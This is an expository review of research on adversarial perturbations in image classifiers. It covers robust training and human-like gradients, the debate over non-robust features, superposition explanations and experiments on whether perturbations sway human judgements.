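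Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks, using another network to estimate the directions along the sheet. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity off the sheet fell steadily, while sensitivity along it at first stayed about the same. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the sheet fell as well, and accuracy dropped sharply. The gradients looked most natural at an intermediate strength of training and less natural beyond it.

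The team used a program that predicts perceived similarity, rather than human judges, to compare the gradients with the output of an image-generating model. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must have this effect. Still, the explanation accounts for why quite different training methods give similar results, and it correctly predicts that too much robustness makes those results worse.

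Two other accounts are broadly compatible with it. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, separate adversarial training into a part that places the boundary between classes correctly and a part that makes the scores change smoothly. They give visual evidence that the two together are enough to produce recognisable features. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) uses energy, a number that is low for images a network treats as likely. It argues that adversarial training makes the energy low and flat around real images, which would help explain why following the gradient of a robust classifier can produce natural-looking images.

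### Explanations based on mixed features

Other explanations concern how networks store features. According to *Feature Purification* (2020), ordinary training leaves small, dense mixtures of many features in the weights, and perturbations exploit these mixtures. Adversarial training removes the mixtures, so perturbations made afterward contain fewer features and look more like actual images.

Gorton and Lewis make a related proposal in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An attacker who raises each of the 50 by one unit raises the reading for "dog" by 5 without adding anything dog-like. Such a perturbation could look meaningless even if each of its 50 components would make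 sense on its own.

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests this happens because the network drops its non-robust features and has fewer left to store. On average, the dropped features interfered with others more than the ones it kept. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, and the effect depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's size. Superposition may therefore be one cause of meaningless-looking perturbations, but it can't yet explain the human-looking gradients of robust networks in general.

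Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency strikes back*, traced much of the fine, speckled noise in gradients to the steps that shrink an image inside a convolutional network. One such step, max-pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the gradient flows back only to that value's position, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. The noise followed a similar trend in an untrained ResNet-50, and it was weaker when the team replaced max-pooling with averaging. A speckled gradient therefore doesn't always mean that a network has learned features people can't see.

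### Larger perturbations in the wrong places

Perturbations have changed as networks have become more accurate. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks: 127 convolutional networks, 123 vision transformers, 15 hybrids and, apparently, 18 that they had trained themselves. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that changed a network's answer.

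They compared each perturbation with a human importance map from ClickMe, an online game in which people mark the parts of a picture that help to identify the object. Players tend to mark an animal's face, a car's front and wheels, and an aeroplane's cockpit and wings. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is high when an attack makes its largest changes in the places that players marked as most important.

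More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (correlation 0.70), but their perturbations matched the human maps less well (correlation −0.53). The average match was 0.38 for MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 79% accuracy on ImageNet, and −0.15 for EVA, a giant transformer with nearly 90% accuracy. The attack on EVA mainly changed the background.

Image size may partly explain the first correlation. The largest EVA network takes images 336 pixels wide, while many others take images 224 pixels wide. Changing every pixel by the same amount gives an L2 length 1.5 times as large on the wider image. An L-infinity limit avoids this problem, and Linsley and colleagues report the same pattern under that limit. However, they describe the relevant figure, 0.72, once as the correlation with accuracy and once as the correlation between the two measures of perturbation size. Their main attack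 also took only three steps, so it may have missed smaller perturbations that would have worked.

Higher accuracy isn't necessarily the reason for the poorer match. Transformers needed larger perturbations than convolutional networks and matched the human maps less well, and the most accurate networks also differed from the others in size and training data. The trend across a decade of networks therefore doesn't show which change was responsible.

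The trend nevertheless suggests that the averaging experiment might show the object less clearly with recent transformers, if their perturbations fall mostly on the background. Nobody appears to have tried this.

A good match with a human map also doesn't show what a perturbation looks like. Meaningless speckle confined to a monkey's face would score much better than a neat drawing of a banana in the background. The team expected attacks on important regions to affect people too, and so to be easier to notice, but they did not show the perturbed images to anyone.

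### Training on human importance maps

Linsley and colleagues then changed the match directly with a training method called the neural harmonizer. Fel and colleagues had introduced it in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), after finding that the pixels important to networks matched the human maps less well as the networks became more accurate. The method adds a second term to the usual loss:

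loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σᵢ ‖Pᵢ(network's map) − Pᵢ(human map)‖₂

The network's map comes from its gradient. Pᵢ shrinks both maps to the i-th of several sizes, and λ sets how much the match between them counts. The full formula also rescales the maps and penalises large weights. Nearly 200,000 training images had human maps.

Attacks on the harmonized networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network. On a picture of a monkey, for example, the perturbation distorted the face and left the rest of the image almost untouched. The perturbations needed to fool a harmonized ResNet-50 had an average length of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonized network was 14 percentage points more accurate on clean images.

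The better match is expected, because the training moves the gradient onto the regions people marked and the attack follows the gradient. Krishnamachari and colleagues' training experiment with spatial frequencies worked in much the same way. The harmonizer result shows that training can control where perturbations fall, but not that harmonized networks recognise a monkey's face the way people do.

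Newer studies have mostly repeated the gradient measurements without attacks. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, again found that the match with human maps rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched best, accounting for about half of the variation in the human maps. Among the more accurate networks, neither design nor training data explained the differences in match.

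Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the training goal from only classifying images to only modelling what images look like, while keeping the network's design and data the same. A mixture with 30% weight on modelling images matched the ClickMe maps best. Because only the training goal changed, this is better evidence about causes than a comparison of existing networks, and it fits the idea that human-looking gradients depend on learning something about natural images. But Thomas Serre of Brown University co-authored all these studies of human maps, and they all rely on ClickMe, so an independent replication with different maps would be valuable.

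## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A perturbation that looks like speckle may still contain patterns that help classify ordinary photographs. In 2019 a group at MIT showed this by training networks on perturbed images whose labels all looked wrong to people. The networks still classified ordinary images much better than chance. Later experiments found perturbations without such patterns, and researchers still disagree about what the patterns are.

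### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it is. Suppose there are two classes, with y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs, and scale f so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the class on average:

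E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the class after the worst perturbation the size limit allows:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful, but an attacker can reverse it, so that on average it points to the wrong class.

Suppose, for example, that cat fur has fine stripes with pixel values 103 97 103 97, and dog fur has stripes with values 97 103 97 103. Suppose also that cats are 100 levels brighter than their background and dogs are 100 levels darker. Either feature alone would classify every ordinary photograph correctly. With ε = 8, the attacker can change the cat's stripes to 95 105 95 105, a stronger version of the dog's, but can only shrink the brightness difference from 100 levels to 84. In scaled units, y · f falls from 1 to −1.67 for the stripes and from 1 to 0.84 for the brightness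 difference, so the stripes are non-robust and the brightness difference is robust.

People would probably overlook the stripes and rely on the brightness difference, but ordinary training gives a network no reason to do the same.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real perturbations contain useful features in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on labelled images.
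2. Perturb each training image until this network gives a chosen wrong answer.
3. Label the perturbed image with that wrong answer, so that a photograph of a cat might now have the label "deer".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, typically changing a pixel value by about 2 levels. To a person, the photographs in the new training set look mislabelled. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network should learn nothing that helps it classify ordinary images.

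The team chose the wrong labels in two ways. In the random version, every image got a random target class. In the fixed version, every class moved one place along the list, so all cats became "deer" and all deer became "dog". The second image collection, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. These are the accuracies on ordinary test images:

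| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other column is harder to compare with chance because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in that dataset are dogs.

Two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the result with their own version of the experiment (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*). In the same discussion, Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from a different network's ordinary mistakes. The reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), explains this with the example of a network that has learned to associate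 green backgrounds with frogs. It labels a horse on grass as "frog", and a new network trained on that label learns the same association, which is often correct. Perturbations seem to pass on what the first network learned in much the same way, but through patterns that, unlike a green background, people cannot see.

### Why the fixed version is stricter

With random labels, a robust feature can leak into the result. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a perfectly robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that a perturbation can change by at most 0.1. Before the attack, half the images with the new label "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages zero. The attack raises it by 0.1 in all of them, to 1.1 for the cats and −0.9 for the dogs. The average becomes 0.1 for the label "cat" and −0.1 for "dog". A network could learn from this small difference that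 higher values mean "cat", which is also correct for ordinary images.

In the fixed version, every cat has the label "dog" and a value of 0.9 for the same feature, and every dog has the label "cat" and a value of −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would get every ordinary image wrong, so any correct answers must come from features that the perturbation did reverse.

Goh estimated that leakage slightly raises accuracy in the random version, and found no sign of it in the fixed one. Consistent with this, when Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network as a control, the new network scored 25.2% with random labels but only 5.8% with fixed ones. A robust network relies on few non-robust features for the perturbations to change, so much of the 25.2% may be leakage.

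The fixed version also shows which features a new network relies on when the two kinds conflict. The network trained on perturbations from an ordinary network gave the correct answer for 43.7% of ordinary test images and the shifted answer, such as "deer" for a cat, for 16.2%, so it relied mostly on the faint patterns. The network trained on perturbations from the robust network gave the shifted answer for 65.5%, so it relied mostly on the visible animal.

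The experiment shows more than the definitions require. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, a and b, always have the same value in ordinary photographs, 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature 10a − 9b then classifies perfectly, but lowering a by 0.1 and raising b by 0.1 changes a cat's score from 1 to 9 − 9.9 = −0.9. The definitions count this as a useful non-robust feature, although it adds no information to the average of the two pixels. Nakkiran objected that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart of this kind, so the definition reveals little about the data.

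A feature like this would fail the relabelling test. All the images relabelled "dog" would have a slightly below b, and all those relabelled "cat" would have a slightly above b. In ordinary images a and b are equal, so a network that learned this rule could not use it to classify them. The networks in the experiment did well on ordinary images, so the perturbations in their training images must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images.

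### Perturbations without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find perturbations without these patterns. An ordinary targeted attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane might make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, and other networks would respond to the blue as well. To avoid such changes, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design and lowered the sum of two losses at every step:

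loss of the attacked network for the wrong class + average loss of the ten others for the correct class

The perturbation therefore has to fool one network without affecting the rest. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. "Transfer" is how often a freshly trained network gave the target answer, and the last two columns show how a network trained on the relabelled images (fixed version) classified ordinary ones:

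| Attack | Success on attacked network | Transfer | Correct answers after retraining | Shifted answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Built not to transfer | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both attacks fooled the original network almost every time, but a new network learned hardly anything useful from the second attack's images, only the wrong labels for the visible objects. With ordinary perturbations, Nakkiran's retrained network also followed the visible object more often than the faint patterns, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. The preference for non-robust features evidently depends on the details of the attack and training.

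Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to exploit. The images were all black or all white with a little random pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. On this task, a simple classifier can resist changes of up to 45% of the brightness range. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost all test images after a change of 0.5%, just over one brightness level. When Nakkiran stopped the training early, the network was robust. The vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels, and inspecting the images would not have revealed it.

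Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to show only that fixing such flaws would not be enough, not that the flaws didn't exist. They also pointed out that the perturbations that didn't transfer were the ones a new network couldn't learn from, as their theory predicts. Ilyas and colleagues had seen the same link across five network designs, where the designs that learned most from a ResNet-50's relabelled perturbations were also fooled by those perturbations most often.

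### How many attacks exploit flaws of one network?

Nakkiran had to take special steps to avoid useful features, so those results don't show how often an ordinary attack succeeds without using them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They call a perturbation that exploits a flaw of one trained network an "adversarial bug", and they call patterns that correlate with a class in the data "data features".

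To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. They averaged the copies' output probabilities and measured how far the perturbation moved them, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

score = distance between outputs for the clean and perturbed image / average distance between outputs for ordinary images of the two classes

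If a cat perturbed towards "dog" scores about 1, the perturbation affects the other copies as much as the difference between a typical cat and a typical dog does. A score near 0 means that the perturbation hardly affects them, so it probably exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network.

A second test supports this distinction. Crawford and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images with ε = 16, then applied the random changes used in the network's training: flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. After an ordinary attack, 95.1% of the images kept their target label. With Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to their original class. Most of the perturbations built not to transfer evidently depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. This may partly be because fooling one network without fooling four others probably takes more precision than just fooling one.

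Crawford and colleagues then sorted ordinary attacks by size. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, and so probably exploited a flaw of one network:

| ε | Ordinary network | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
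| 16 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks of size 1 on an ordinary network seem to exploit flaws of that network, but almost none seem to at size 8. For the adversarially trained network, this shift happens at larger sizes because its features are harder to change. Changing them enough took about 13 levels on average, compared with about 3 for the ordinary network.

Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It made single-network flaws rarer, but a change of only about 3 levels was still enough to alter the features, so the two weaknesses seem to be at least partly separate.

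The percentages for the smallest perturbations may be too high. At ε = 1 the attack succeeded on only a third of the images, probably including many that the network had nearly got wrong anyway. A slight change to a real feature could make the network misclassify such an image without moving the other copies' probabilities much, and the score would count this as a flaw. The score can also be too low, because the copies share a design and a training set and so may share flaws that have nothing to do with the data.

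At ε = 8, a common perturbation size in attack research, these errors hardly matter for the ordinary network, because almost all successful attacks also changed the other copies' outputs.

### Small parts of visible patterns

A pattern that looks meaningless in a perturbation may still be part of something people recognise. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish two kinds of non-robust features. Some, which they call "entangled" with robust features, respond to small parts of a recognisable pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Others respond to unrelated quirks of the image collection. A network that uses the nose texture is detecting part of a dog, but an attacker can change that texture without changing the dog's shape.

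To look for entangled features, they trained networks on relabelled perturbations, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and tested them on specially rebuilt images. For each test image, say of a dog, they started from a random other image and adjusted its pixels until a robust network responded to it much as it did to the dog. The rebuilt image kept the label "dog". In principle, it contains only the dog patterns that the robust network uses. A network that had learned only unrelated quirks should then do no better than chance. The ranges cover rebuilt images from four robust networks, trained against perturbations of different sizes:

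| Images | Chance | Trained on random labels | Trained on fixed wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 21–23% | 11–14% |
| ImageNet-9 (nine broad classes) | 11% | 24–31% | 22–24% |

All the results are above chance, but only slightly in the stricter fixed-label version on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network scored 56% to 80% on the same rebuilt CIFAR-10 images. Springer and colleagues treat the fixed-label accuracy as a lower bound, because robust features reduce the network's accuracy in that version. The ImageNet-9 results are more convincing because they are about twice chance even with fixed labels.

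The test also assumes that rebuilding an image copies only robust patterns, which is doubtful. Crawford and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on images rebuilt like this, and at ε = 8 its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They concluded that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features, which they see as a further sign that robust and non-robust features are entangled. But a robust network could also respond weakly to an unrelated non-robust pattern, and the rebuilding would then copy that too. The experiment therefore shows that robust and non-robust patterns occur together, but not that one is part of the other.

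The way attacks transfer between networks gives some indirect support for this. Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks computed on an ordinary network rarely worked on networks of other designs, while attacks computed on a very slightly robust one worked much more often. They suggest that different networks may rely on different small parts of a dog, but are more likely to respond similarly to the dog as a whole.

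### Other kinds of training

Some researchers doubt that patterns useful only for classification should be called features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They used three such training methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same photograph as a pair. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. The team used each method to train networks on images rebuilt to contain either robust or non-robust features, then added a simple classifier to each network.

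Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by what the same method achieved with ordinary photographs, then took the lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary supervised training. The result was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones on CIFAR-10, and 0.672 and 0.134 on Tiny ImageNet. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training and contain little real information about the image.

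A simpler explanation may be how the team made the non-robust images. They started from photographs of other objects, so an image labelled "ship" might visibly show a frog. In supervised training, the label directs the network to the faint ship pattern. When a network is trained to fill in missing patches instead, learning about the frog helps a lot, and learning about a pattern that changes pixel values by only a few levels helps very little. Robust images look like the class on their label, so learning about the visible object also helps the network predict the label.

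Li and colleagues also tested transfer, which is less open to this objection. They attacked networks trained with each method and tried the perturbed images on the other networks. The attacks transferred well between three network designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between methods, even when the networks had the same design. This suggests that the patterns an attack changes depend more on the training goal than on the network's design. Those patterns still help a classifier with photographs it has never seen, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues meant by "useful".

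### A perturbation made of meaningful patterns

If a network stores its features in superposition, with overlapping directions, a meaningless-looking perturbation may be a mixture of meaningful patterns. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, work out which features an attacker should change. If feature i is present by an amount aᵢ and has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, then the network's reading of feature j is

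reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features

The second part is interference. It is zero if the directions are at right angles to each other. To push the answer from class s to class t with the smallest L2 perturbation, the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its alignment with the difference between the two classes:

change in feature i ∝ vᵢ · (v_t − v_s)

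This assumes a linear network that reads each class along the same direction it uses to store that class, which was roughly true of the small networks the team trained.

Suppose a network has to store five patterns, one each for cat, dog, ship, frog and lorry, in only two dimensions. It spaces them evenly around a circle, 72° apart. The image is a pure cat, and the attacker wants the answer "dog". The cat direction is (1, 0) and the dog direction is (0.31, 0.95), so the difference is (−0.69, 0.95). The ship direction is (−0.81, 0.59), and its alignment with that difference is 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.12. For the dog pattern itself, the alignment is only 0.69. With a quarter of these values as the perturbation, we get:

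| Pattern | Angle | Amount before | Change | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 1 | −0.17 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Dog | 72° | 0 | +0.17 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Ship | 144° | 0 | +0.28 | −0.81 | −0.11 |
| Frog | 216° | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Lorry | 288° | 0 | −0.28 | 0.31 | −0.39 |

The network now classifies the image as "dog", though the image still contains 0.83 of the cat pattern and only 0.17 of the dog. The largest changes are a faint ship and the negative of a lorry. Changing only those two patterns, by 0.32 each, would also produce this classification. If the attacker changed only the cat and dog patterns, each would have to change by 0.5 just to reach a tie, and the image would then really be half dog.

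The five patterns would look jumbled if they were overlaid at low strength, and hundreds of them would probably look like noise. Anyone who did make out the ship would be misled about the network's answer, because the network's score for "ship" is still well below its scores for "dog" and "cat".

This theory predicts attacks on small artificial networks very well. Stevinson and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 between the perturbations from a standard attack and those from their formula. In 1,000 attempts, no adversarial perturbation succeeded against networks with enough dimensions for every class, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true class. How often attacks transferred between two networks depended on whether the networks had arranged their features alike. The transfer rate was 5% when the inputs were independent, so the networks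 could arrange their features differently, and 98% when patterns in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. The team trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output and checked whether the overlap between classes predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. For instance, an attack that changed the classification from "lorry" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional networks were only 59% accurate on clean images, compared with 89% for the others, so interference in the last layer may explain little about attacks on an ordinary, accurate classifier. Strong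 weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 even without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only cause.

Superposition in earlier layers could matter more, though it is harder to measure. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's activity into separate features. In the last stage of an ImageNet ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 features on average, while images after a multi-step attack activated 351. We would expect this increase if the attack nudges many features at once. However, images after a one-step attack activated only 128. An autoencoder may also need more features to describe any activity unlike its training data.

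The superposition account is compatible with the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from perturbations because the mixtures are made of useful features. The new network presumably has to mix its features in a similar way for this to work. In the five-pattern example, a network that stored its patterns without overlap would learn from the relabelled cats that faint ships mean "dog", which would not help it classify ordinary photographs.

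### What each account predicts about edges and textures

If attacks work by reversing useful non-robust features, they should act mainly through faint detail, such as fine fur texture and weak edges. This fits the finding that strong edges usually survive an attack, and the accuracy that networks can reach using fine detail nearly invisible to people. But the relabelling experiment tested whole perturbations, so it can't show whether the useful patterns were textures, weak edges or something people have no name for.

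The entanglement account makes the narrower prediction that the altered textures and edges should belong to parts of the object, like the nose or the whiskers, and that changing the background should matter less. In the averaging experiment, perturbations restricted to the object did more damage than those restricted to the background, but skin patterns that no person would recognise could equally explain this. If Li and colleagues are right about shortcuts, the altered patterns should also depend on the training goal, so an attack on a network trained to fill in missing patches would change different textures from an attack on a classifier.

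There is no reason to expect flaws specific to one network to follow the edges or textures in a photograph. Any visible pattern they produce should change when someone retrains the network from new starting weights, and averaging over many networks should remove it. The objects that appeared in averaged perturbations therefore can't come from these flaws, but the flaws could account for part of the speckle that the averaging removed.

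If superposition causes adversarial perturbations, they should mix edges and textures from several classes, including classes unrelated to the photograph or the target. A perturbation that changes a network's classification from cat to dog might contain traces of ships and lorries, and the same traces should appear in perturbations for other networks that arrange their features similarly.

A variation on the relabelling experiment could help decide between these accounts. The experimenter would add only the part of the perturbation that falls on edges, or only the part in textured areas, and train a new network on each set of images. The networks' accuracy on ordinary images would then show where the useful patterns are.

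## How far perturbations shift human judgements

Perturbations that look like noise can shift people's judgements, but usually only by a few percentage points. Perturbations from robust networks can have much larger effects, although the strongest ones visibly change what the picture shows. Some early studies were more indirect and tested whether people could guess which wrong label a network had given an image.

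### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and asked them to guess the labels. Five of their eight experiments used "fooling images", which an algorithm generates from scratch so that a network confidently classifies them as some object. The network AlexNet classified one of these images, a golden blob, as a bagel.

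In the first experiment, about 200 people looked at 48 fooling images. For each one, they chose between the network's label and a label taken at random from the other images. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. For the later experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who beat chance, which never fell below 81%.

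Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure says little about how often people and networks agree. In one experiment, participants had to choose from all 48 labels for each of the 48 images, so someone who guessed would expect one match. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. The chances for a blindfolded participant are:

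no match: (47/48)⁴⁸ ≈ 36%

one match: 48 × (1/48) × (47/48)⁴⁷ ≈ 37%

two or more: ≈ 26%

By this method, about 45% of people guessing at random (26% plus half of 37%) would count as agreeing with the network. The actual figure was 88%, so chance alone doesn't explain the agreement. But in the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the network on even half of the images.

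Dujmović and colleagues therefore worked out the average agreement in every experiment:

| Images | Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images with clear patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| The same | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| The same | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
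| The same | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images like television static | Match a label to one of eight images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

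The first and third rows use the same images, so they can be compared. If people recognise the network's answer in some images and guess in the rest, an average of 74% with two labels would mean that they recognise it in 48% of the images, but an average of 10% with 48 labels would mean only 8%. People evidently can often tell that "bagel" suits a golden blob better than a random label does, but they can rarely pick "bagel" from a long list.

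### Tempting labels and different images

Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments of their own. In the first, 200 people labelled ten of the fooling images, choosing from four labels for each. For half of the participants, the three wrong labels were random, and average agreement with the network was 49.8%. For the other half, the wrong labels named things that shared an obvious feature with the image. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Average agreement in this group was 28.5%, where chance was 25%.

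The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. The algorithm produced five fooling images for each class, and a separate group of people picked the ones that looked most and least like the class. When the wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network well above chance on the images that looked most like their class and below chance on those that looked least like it, although the network was over 99% confident about both.

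The team also made new static-like images that fooled either AlexNet or a ResNet-18. People asked to pick the right image from three did no better than chance, and no image scored significantly above chance. They did no better with images that at least nine out of ten networks classified the same way. When the wrong labels were tempting, people chose the networks' answer slightly less often than chance.

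The two sets of results are compatible. Some fooling images contain colours or shapes that suit the network's label, and people use them to rule out labels that don't fit. How much this helps depends on the alternative labels. The researchers chose the tempting labels by eye to be confusing, so the 28.5% figure comes from a hard test and the 49.8% figure from an easy one.

Neither study provides much evidence about ordinary perturbations. A fooling image has no original object for people to see, and the attacks on real objects that Zhou and Firestone used were all visible. These attacks changed up to 14% of a digit's pixels, put a patch of noise in a corner or gave a 3D model a strange surface. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could guess the network's answer for a certain photograph of a panda, which a faint perturbation causes it to label "gibbon". They also pointed out that a cloud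 can look like a dog without appearing to be one, a difference that neither a network's labels nor their participants' answers could record.

### Choosing between two versions of a photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested fainter perturbations with a more sensitive method. In their Experiments 2 to 4, people viewed two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted, then chose the one that looked more like a particular thing, such as a cat. Because both versions showed the same object, the object couldn't determine the choice, and even a weak influence from the perturbation could show up.

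The perturbations had sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The experiments had 389, 396 and 389 participants, all online, with about 100 for each target class or pair of classes. The team attacked six networks at once. During the attack, the program also rotated, resized and shifted the image at random so that the perturbation would still work on different screens and at different distances. The results therefore apply to perturbations built to work in many settings, and a perturbation computed on one network for one fixed view might have less effect on people.

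Experiment 2 used photographs that already showed the class named in the question. For example, participants saw two versions of a cat photograph, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other away from it, and answered "Which image looks more cat-like?" This is a natural question when both images show a cat. But the perturbation towards "cat" might simply sharpen the photograph and the other blur it, and people might find a sharper cat more cat-like.

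Experiment 3 used two versions of a photograph of something other than a cat. One had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right. This control is stricter than the upside-down one from 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. Like the earlier control, it matches only the perturbations, not the finished images. In a separate test, people found the versions with the unmirrored perturbation more distorted. Someone who always picked the more distorted picture would therefore seem to follow the attack, but the team's further analysis indicated that people had not chosen on this basis.

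Experiment 4 deals with both problems. Participants saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they were asked which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. If they simply preferred the sharper, more distorted or more noticeable picture, they would choose the same one whatever the question, so they could score above 50% overall only if their choice depended on the class in the question.

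Experiment 4 is weakened by its question, which makes little sense because neither omelette looks like a cat. People may have interpreted it in different ways, but this would mostly add random variation and push the result towards 50%. A simple cue could still explain the result. If the perturbation towards "cat" made the omelette slightly more orange, people might choose it for its colour without seeing anything shaped like a cat. The perturbation would still have affected their judgement, but not by making them see a cat feature such as a faint ear.

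The perturbations shifted people's choices in the intended direction in all three experiments. The average shift above 50% was 3 to 5 percentage points in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 points in Experiments 3 and 4 (95% confidence intervals). The shift was above chance for all twelve target classes or pairs of classes, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. When people classified single images, they made few mistakes even at perturbation size 16, so the perturbations had not changed what the photographs appeared to show.

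The team also compared people with a network that was not used to make the perturbations. Images that shifted the network more tended to shift people more, but the correlations were only 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18. Noise in the human data may partly explain these low values. If the trials were spread evenly, each image pair received about 24 answers, which gives a margin of error larger than the effect.

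### What a two-point shift means

With perturbations of size 2, people in Experiment 4 chose the version that matched the question on 52% of trials. The network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. If every answer either follows the perturbation or is a 50/50 guess, people followed it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

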